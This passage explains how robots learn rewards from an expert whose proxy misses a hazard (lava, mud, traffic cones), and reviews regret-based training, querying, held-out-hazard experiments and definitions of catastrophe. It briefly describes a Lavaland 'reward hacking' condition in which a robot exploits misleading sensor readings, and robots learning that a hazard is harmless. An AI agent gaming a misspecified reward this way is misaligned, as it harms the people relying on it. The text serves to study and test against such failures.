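The learner can only choose from the environments it has, however well it selects. If none of the ten maps contained lava, the lava weight would fall entirely under the term in the earlier bound that more demonstrations cannot reduce.

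### Training where the regret is highest

The robot can also practise without an expert, in environments chosen for high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call an environment "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can do badly under the true goal. The test map is distinguishing because the shortcut is optimal under Alice's proxy and loses 194 under her true reward.

Ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place when few training environments distinguish the proxy from the true goal. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that 1% of the training environments are distinguishing. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere can lose at most 0.01 on average, so a training method that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may produce that policy. If most environments after deployment are distinguishing, the same policy can do very badly.

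Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across environments. A policy that can observe which environment it is in could in principle have zero regret in all of them. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of that ideal therefore loses at most 0.01 in any environment, however rare it was in training.

Two practical methods approximate this. One keeps a collection of the environments with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other also edits those environments to create new ones. Training could still prevent the failure if none of the original environments was distinguishing, as long as the edits could produce distinguishing ones. For Alice's robot, someone would have to supply an editing tool that can add lava.

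Both methods need an estimate of the best return possible in each environment, and errors in that estimate can seriously hurt performance. In a task with keys and chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated the best return from the highest score the agent had achieved so far, and the editing method did worse than training on random environments. With the exact best return, the editing method was robust in all three of their tasks, as long as the training distribution included some distinguishing environments.

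Both methods also need a correct reward in every environment they might select. Practicing on the lava map with Alice's recovered reward would teach the robot to cross the lava. An engineer with only a posterior over rewards can still calculate regret, but she should use it to choose where to ask Alice for demonstrations, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do.

### When the expert keeps acting on the proxy

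Suppose the learner offers Alice lava weights of −10 and 0 on the test map. If she knows about the danger, she chooses −10, and with β = 1 the learner's probability for that weight rises from one third to 99.75%. If she doesn't know about it, she prefers the shortcut and almost always chooses 0, and the probability of −10 falls to about four in ten million.

Even a cautious planner, which would have taken the detour before the question, would now send the robot into the lava. If it samples 1,000 rewards from the new posterior, it is very unlikely to draw a lava weight of −10, so the shortcut will almost certainly look better under every sample. With the true lava weight at −100, this single answer lowers the robot's true reward by 194.

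A sound answer was worth 10.67 to this planner on average, so asking is worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 in 19 answers are mistakes of this kind. The engineer cannot estimate that rate from Alice's earlier driving.

Choosing the environment carefully does not remove the problem. If Alice demonstrates on the test map and crosses the lava, the same calculation leaves 0 and +10 as the only plausible weights. The shortcut is the best route under both, so the map's regret falls from 4.67 to nearly zero, and Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule would be unlikely to choose the map again. Villin and colleagues' information gain also falls with each demonstration on the map, because it measures how much the learner could still find out about the reward Alice is acting on.

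The error term that Villin and colleagues add for an imperfect expert covers only small mistakes, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. On an eight-step version of the test map, with the feature size and the expert's consistency both set to 1, the term allows Alice's proxy to differ from her true reward by at most about 0.014 in the directions that the maps reveal, but her proxy omits a penalty of 100.

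A new environment with lava therefore helps only if Alice notices the lava, understands what it does to the robot and responds according to her true reward. The learner could assign a probability to Alice being unaware of the danger, as in the earlier calculation with q. It would then give her answer less weight, and the robot would keep more of its original caution.

### Showing the outcome instead of asking for another demonstration

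Alice's proxy is wrong about lava because she does not realize that the robot could be lost there. She presumably does not want to lose it. A question to her can be worded to mention this risk or leave it out.

| Request | What Alice sees | Likely response if she is unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Drive the robot across this map | The terrain | She takes the shortcut |
| Choose between these two routes | Two lines on the map | She picks the shorter one |
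| Set a weight for lava | The name of a feature | She guesses, or asks what lava does |
| Approve this predicted result | The robot destroyed halfway along | She rejects the shortcut |

Another demonstration would reveal the danger to Alice only if she watched lava damage the robot, which the engineer wants to avoid. A simulator could show her the same result safely. The engineer would have to model what lava does to the robot, using tests or information from the manufacturer, but could leave Alice to judge how bad the damage is.

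Some proposed systems partly address this problem. *Active Inverse Reward Design* lets the designer judge proxies by the routes they produce, on the grounds that people evaluate behaviour better than they write rewards. Liampas proposes an interface that displays those routes and highlights where they differ. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by He and Dragan that searches for unusual environments in which the designer's proxy fails, so that she can revise it. In all three cases, seeing a route across orange cells would not help Alice if she did not know what the orange cells were, so the display would also need to show the consequence of crossing them.

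Predicted outcomes can also mislead. If the simulator treats lava as ordinary ground, it will show the robot arriving safely, and Alice will approve the shortcut with more confidence than before. A demonstration on real terrain at least exposes the robot to real physics. An engineer could use both, showing Alice the predicted outcome first and asking for a demonstration only once she understands the danger.

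### Who supplies the candidate hazards

These methods choose the best question from a set that the engineer has prepared. That set can include a question about lava only if the engineer provides an environment that contains lava, a feature that distinguishes it from other terrain, and candidate rewards that penalize it enough to change the route. With the narrow prior from earlier, which allows only −2, 0 and +2, the regret on the test map is zero, so the learner gains nothing by asking about lava.

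To find hazards she has not thought of, the engineer can ask people who maintain the robot what has damaged it before, or use a vision-language model to suggest dangers and add them to the simulator. Liampas's robot collects new environments as it works, which can bring in hazards that nobody listed, but only if its sensors register the terrain as new and the robot stops before entering it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that other methods may be necessary if no distinguishing environment is available before deployment, and point to work in which an agent detects an unfamiliar situation and asks an expert what to do.

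## Testing on terrain the expert never saw

An engineer can't test a robot against a hazard nobody has thought of, but she can keep a known hazard out of training and see what the robot does when it first encounters it. Two early experiments, published in 2017 and 2021, did this. In both, a learner that tracked its uncertainty entered the hazard less often than one that didn't. Both were small simulations, though, and in the second the robot's caution came largely from the prior.

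### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design (IRD) in a grid world they call Lavaland. A random generator draws the maps, favouring layouts in which neighbouring cells match, so the terrain forms patches. It also keeps the terrain close to set proportions, which are 70% dirt and 30% grass for training maps, and 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava for test maps.

The experiment had four versions, which differ in what the robot can sense:

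| Version | What the robot senses | How lava appears in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator per terrain, including lava | As lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors with indicators for dirt, grass and target | As grass to one sensor, target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell | As an unfamiliar pattern of numbers |
| Classifier | A label of dirt, grass or target, computed from the 50 numbers | As one of the three labels |

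In the first two versions, the experimenters drew the proxy reward at random. In the other two, the proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In a replication, the robot should keep collecting the target's reward until time runs out. If the run ended when the robot reached the target, it could earn more by driving around on dirt, since eleven cells of dirt would be worth more than the target.

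Each version compared a literal agent with IRD agents that used the two approximations of the normalising constant described earlier. The IRD agents planned for the worst case. The score was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present these shares in a bar chart. In the version with indicators, the IRD agents largely avoided both the lava and the cells that looked like a target to only one sensor. The pattern was essentially the same in the raw-observation version, even without a lava indicator. Every method did much worse in the classifier version.

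Part of the difficulty is that the classifier may label a lava cell as target. A 100-cell map with 5% lava has five lava cells. If the classifier gave each of them one of its three labels at random, there would be an 87% chance that it labeled at least one as target. The labels also make it harder for the IRD agent to infer the designer's reward.

The score covers only contact with lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have a perfect record. The training maps had no lava, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planning rule after a preliminary comparison on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions, so they already knew that the rule suited this hazard. In the side-effect version, the literal agent had a random lava weight, so it must sometimes have avoided lava by luck.

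Two later papers adapted Lavaland without repeating the original comparison. In *Self Reward Design with Fine-grained Interpretability*, Tjoa and Guan (2021) built a small neural network by hand, setting each weight for a stated purpose. One component makes the robot avoid tiles it doesn't recognise. They report about 90% accuracy on their version of Lavaland, with 10% randomness left in for exploration. This result doesn't show whether IRD infers the right uncertainty, because they designed the robot to avoid unknown tiles.

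Liampas simulated a robot that encountered new features in each batch of grid maps, and replaced the contact score with two others. The first was regret, the true reward the robot lost compared with a planner that knew the true reward. The second was the variance of the route's reward across the robot's candidate reward functions. While the robot was very uncertain, cautious planning roughly halved the variance but sacrificed a lot of reward. This loss disappeared only at about the point where the ordinary planner also became optimal and caution was no longer needed.

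Measuring the variance in a robot's reward estimates is a poor substitute for testing the robot on terrain that contains the hazard, because a robot that is certain lava is harmless will show no variance on a route through it.

### A simulated ground robot and unseen mud

Ellis and colleagues used a more realistic simulation and left mud out of the demonstrations. They simulated a Clearpath Warthog, a wheeled ground vehicle, in a village with grass, asphalt, buildings and trees. For the demonstrations, a person drove it almost entirely on asphalt, in a part of the village without mud. The robot then had to reach waypoints elsewhere, where mud lay on or near the shortest route.

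Their method, Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning, settles on one weight per terrain at the end of training, so the robot can plan with a single cost map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot has to plan with many sampled rewards at once. The weights come from the following steps:

1. Let each terrain's weight be −2, −1, 0 or 1. With three terrains, this gives 64 candidate rewards.
2. Give every candidate the same prior probability, except the four in which all three weights are equal. These get zero, because a reward that treats all terrain alike makes any demonstration look optimal.
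3. Update the probabilities on the demonstrations, using the maximum entropy model with a low confidence in the driver (β = 0.3).
4. For each terrain, compute how spread out the probabilities of its four possible weights are.
5. If the spread reaches 1 − ε, use the lowest permitted weight, −2. Otherwise, use the average weight.

The spread in step 4 is the normalised entropy

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k) / log₂ n

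where p(k) is the probability of weight k and n is the number of possible weights. It is 0 when the weight is certain and 1 when all the values are equally likely. Ellis and colleagues set ε to 0.01, so the worst-case rule applies only at 0.99 or above.

The printed formula divides a weight's entropy by log₂ n, where n is the number of candidate rewards, 64. A weight with four possible values has an entropy of at most 2 bits, and log₂ 64 is 6, so no terrain could score above one third and the rule would never apply. The published entropies are possible only with n = 4, so implementations should use that value.

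The experiment compared two versions of the method against ordinary maximum entropy IRL. The first used the nearly uniform prior from step 2, and the second used a Dirichlet prior, which lets the engineer express a preference among terrains in advance.

| Learned weight | Maximum entropy IRL | Uniform prior | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 0.567 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Grass | −0.304 | −0.258 | −0.687 |
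| Mud | 0.000 | −0.687 | −1.253 |

Maximum entropy IRL left mud at its starting value of zero, which made it look better than grass. Both Bayesian versions ranked it below grass. Each method then made five runs in each of three test scenarios, always with the same start and goal within a scenario:

| Scenario | Result | Maximum entropy IRL | Uniform prior | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share of path in mud | 31% | 21% | 6% |
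| 1 | Path length | 327 | 336 | 343 |
| 2 | Share of path in mud | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Path length | 267 | 436 | 431 |
| 3 | Share of path in mud | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Path length | 465 | 455 | 493 |

The uniform prior succeeded most clearly in the third scenario, where the robot avoided the mud completely and took a slightly shorter path. In the second, the robot drove 169 units further to avoid about 46 units of mud. The detour makes sense if mud can trap the robot, but not if it only makes the robot dirty. Ellis and colleagues judge each method by the trade-off between mud and path length, because they don't assign mud a true reward.

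The experiment was easier for the robot than a real deployment would be. The simulator supplied the correct terrain label for every pixel, so the robot recognised mud as a separate terrain although it had never driven near any. The robot also mapped each test area before planning. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an indicator for the terrain whose reward is unknown.

### Where the mud weight came from

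Mud's entropy was 0.981, just below the safety rule's threshold of 0.99, so the robot used the average weight of −0.687. Had the rule applied, mud would have received −2.

To see what the average owes to the prior, fix asphalt at 1, a value that the demonstrations make practically certain. Fifteen candidates remain, covering every combination of grass and mud weights except the one in which both are also 1. Mud is worth −2, −1 and 0 in four candidates each, and 1 in three. Its average is therefore

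(4 × (−2) + 4 × (−1) + 4 × 0 + 3 × 1) / 15 = −0.6

This calculation isn't in the paper, but it uses only the published prior. Most of the gap between mud and asphalt existed before the robot learned anything about grass. The demonstrations push asphalt to the top of the permitted range, while a terrain the robot has no information about lands near the middle. With weights of only −1, 0 and 1, the same calculation would give −0.125. The method would treat a newly paved path the same way as mud, provided that the robot had a separate indicator for it.

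The remaining shift in mud's weight, from −0.6 to −0.687, isn't evidence about mud either. It comes from a change in the weight of grass, which also starts at −0.6 in this calculation but has a published weight of −0.258. Training therefore raised the weight of grass, which is odd because the driver avoided it. The change lowers mud's weight because the prior rules out equal weights. As grass becomes more likely to be worth 1, ruling out the case where both are worth 1 removes more of the probability that mud is worth 1.

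Probabilities of 0.281 for each of −2, −1 and 0, and 0.157 for 1, reproduce the published average of −0.687 and entropy of 0.981 for mud. The method would produce the same probabilities if the demonstrations contained no information about mud.

If asphalt had been at 1 and nothing had been learned about grass, mud's entropy would have been 0.995, high enough for the worst-case safety rule to apply. The ban on equal weights, meant to exclude a meaningless reward, therefore helped prevent the rule from applying.

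The rule is also hard to tune. Ellis and colleagues report that at ε = 0.05 both grass and mud dropped to −2, because the entropy of grass was 0.974. Only an ε between about 0.019 and 0.026 would have singled out mud. An engineer who doesn't know which terrain is missing from training has no way to find that range.

The robot still avoided mud in two scenarios out of three, but this success depended on the range of weights that the engineers had chosen. The robot's route on the two-route map depended on that range too.

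### Traffic cones on a real course

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test on a full-size off-road vehicle. A neural network was trained with maximum entropy IRL on about four hours of expert driving to predict a probability distribution over costs for each cell of the surrounding map. The vehicle could then plan using each cell's average cost or its CVaR, here the average over the highest costs.

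The test course was about 1.4 km long and partly covered in snow. Traffic cones, which did not appear in the training data, blocked the trail, and the vehicle had to leave it to get past. With average costs, the vehicle planned a path straight through the cones, but with CVaR it drove around them over the grass.

| Planner | Collisions | Interventions by the safety operator | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
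| Average cost | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| CVaR | 0 | 1 | 4.49 m/s |

The intervention count includes the collisions. The vehicle was about 6% slower with CVaR, which gives some idea of how much the added caution slowed it. These numbers appear to come from a single run per method, so the difference of two collisions is weak evidence. The plans around the cones are more informative because the two cost maps led to different routes past the same unfamiliar object.

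The network had learned from other kinds of obstacles, and a cone presumably resembled some of them enough for part of the distribution to fall on high costs. But lava might resemble none of them, in which case CVaR would not help. Triest and colleagues describe their uncertainty estimate as rudimentary and suggest that a more principled one might handle unfamiliar situations better.

The vehicle also had a rule that made it more cautious when moving fast and less cautious when making little progress. This helps a vehicle that is stuck behind tall grass. But if a vehicle stopped in front of lava, the same rule would gradually lower its caution until it might drive in. A short test could end before that happened, so tests of such a system should include long waits in front of the hazard.

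### How much a clean record proves

With the uniform prior, Ellis and colleagues' robot made five runs without touching mud in the second scenario and five more in the third. Suppose a robot touches the hazard with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest contact rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

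| Clean runs | Contact rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | Above 45% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% |

After five clean runs, a robot might still touch the hazard on four trips out of ten. The table also overstates how much clean runs show in experiments like this one, because runs within a scenario share a start, a goal and a learned reward, and differ only through errors in the robot's mapping. Five such runs are closer to one repeated observation than to five separate tests.

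Ellis and colleagues compared the time spent in mud under the informed prior and under maximum entropy IRL. The difference was statistically significant in all three scenarios, with p-values of 0.0004 or lower. This is good evidence that the two cost maps produce different behaviour on these three routes, but it doesn't show what either would do on other routes or with a different hazard.

For an engineer worried about unforeseen terrain, the relevant sample size is the number of different hazards tested, so a test on mud alone has a sample size of one. If a method avoids one randomly chosen hazard, that rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure on more than 95% of all hazards. Avoiding ten randomly chosen hazards would rule out failure on more than 26%. If only a limited number of runs is possible, it is therefore better to test ten terrains with a few runs each than one terrain with a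 hundred runs.

### A protocol for held-out hazards

These experiments suggest a more demanding test:

1. Choose several terrains whose true reward the expert can state, and hold out one at a time. Remove it from the demonstrations, from the data that trains the perception system, and from any trials used to choose the planner.
2. Add some new terrains that are harmless and some that are valuable.
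3. Fix the prior and the level of caution before the first test run.
4. Vary the length of the safe detour.
5. Record contact with the hazard, the true return, and the extra distance driven to avoid harmless terrain.
6. Repeat everything with wider and narrower priors.

An engineer can hold familiar terrain out of the demonstrations and test the robot on it, with the advantage that its true reward weight is known. For example, Alice can demonstrate on maps without grass, and the engineer can then score the robot on maps with grass, using the true weight of −3. Familiar terrain is rarely as dangerous as lava, so testing severe hazards still requires a simulator.

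Harmless and valuable terrains are there to catch a robot that simply refuses anything new. Put three different unknown terrains in the shortcut on the two-route map, with true weights invented for the purpose:

| New terrain | True weight per cell | Loss if the robot always detours | Loss if it always crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | −100 | 0 | 194 |
| Gravel | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Charging strip | +10 | 26 | 0 |

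The robot that always detours looks perfect when the test includes only lava. Testing on all three terrains reveals its losses, and a method that could tell the terrains apart would score better than either fixed policy.

Needless detours occur in practice. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) reports that its learned cost map was too conservative where grass turned into brush and at the edges of drainage channels, which contributed to longer routes. The paper links the problem to a lack of training examples of unusual but passable terrain.

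Regret on the true reward measures both kinds of mistake in one number. Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2025), in *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning*, scored their cost maps this way across seven environments and a range of user preferences. Their method had the lowest regret in five of the seven environments, and a single average could have hidden the two where it didn't. For a severe hazard, the engineer should still report contact separately, because many small improvements on harmless terrain can offset a lost robot in the average.

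Varying the detour's length shows how far a planner will go to avoid lava, rather than only whether it avoids lava. As noted earlier, a planner accepts detours of up to 22 cells when its lowest lava weight is −10, while the true reward justifies detours of up to 202 cells. A test with only the original 8-cell detour would not reveal this gap.

The last step shows how much of the robot's caution comes from the engineer's prior. A useful control is to keep the learned weights for familiar terrain and set the weight for the new terrain from the prior alone, as in the calculation for mud. If the robot then behaves just as it did after training, the demonstrations contributed nothing to its caution about that terrain. The engineer can still rely on the prior, but she should report that she did and give the range of priors over which the result holds.

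A separate set of runs should put the hazard in the training environment with a driver who doesn't know it is dangerous. Neither Lavaland nor the mud experiment tested this case, even though it is the one where IRL learns that the hazard is harmless.

### What should count as catastrophic

A test also needs a standard for how bad a result is. Regret measures how far a result falls short of the best possible one, so it cannot distinguish a robot that was slightly less useful than it could have been from one that did harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* makes this objection to regret and also rejects the worst possible result as a standard, because only an agent trying to do damage would achieve it, and the usual worry is harm as a by-product of some other goal.

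The paper proposes two other reference points. The baseline value V₀ is what the designer gets if she deploys no agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with her preferences. Formally, the events come from the simplest probability distribution that a computer program can describe, chosen independently of the true reward. In the video game Minecraft, for example, this could mean replacing a city that a player had spent months building with random blocks. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

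V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V₀

At η = 0, the agent has done no better than if nobody had deployed it, and at η = 1, it has left the designer's world no better than an arbitrary one. A robot that knocks over a vase scores below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the distance to V⊥.

Alice's engineer can use the value of leaving the robot parked as the baseline for a pass mark. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 20 and leaving the robot parked is worth 0. The detour then has a total value of 12 and the shortcut −182. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p and otherwise takes the detour, its expected value is 12 − 194p. Once p exceeds about 6.2%, this value is negative and Alice would do better to leave the robot parked. To rule out such a rate with 95% confidence, the engineer needs 47 independent runs in which the robot never takes the shortcut.

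The degree of catastrophe depends on how much of the world the calculation includes. If Alice values her house, garden and robot at 10,000 more than a random arrangement of the same materials, losing 182 gives an η of about 0.02, not far from the vase's. If the same recovered reward sent fifty robots into lava, η would be about 0.91. A test on one robot can't show this, so the engineer has to multiply the result by the number of robots that will share the reward.

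V is also an average, calculated before deployment, so it can hide a rare disaster. A robot that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000 on each trip, and otherwise gains 12, still has an expected value of about 2, which is above the baseline. The engineer would need about 3,000 clean runs to rule out such a risk, so she should report the worst outcomes in simulation as well as the average.

In a related paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same three researchers, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), use different reference points. The first is an agent that follows a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. The second is an agent that knows the environment and competently optimises a reward function chosen without that information. In the situations they have in mind, the first agent is useless but does little harm, like an untrained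 humanoid robot that falls over and stays down, while the second can do enormous damage. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the performance levels of these two agents.

The literal agent in the first two versions of Lavaland resembles the second of these, because it planned competently for a reward that the experimenters had drawn at random. Such tests would benefit from including a robot that moves at random. If a trained robot enters the hazard more often than the random one, its competence is making it less safe. On a small map with lava next to the start, however, even random moves are dangerous, so the engineer should also compare the trained robot with one that stays parked.

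Marklund and colleagues note that patching a reward function after a failure rules out only that failure. If an engineer adds a lava penalty after a failed test, the robot will pass when she repeats the test, but she won't learn how it handles the next unknown terrain. Each round of repairs therefore needs a new held-out hazard, preferably chosen by someone who didn't make the repairs.
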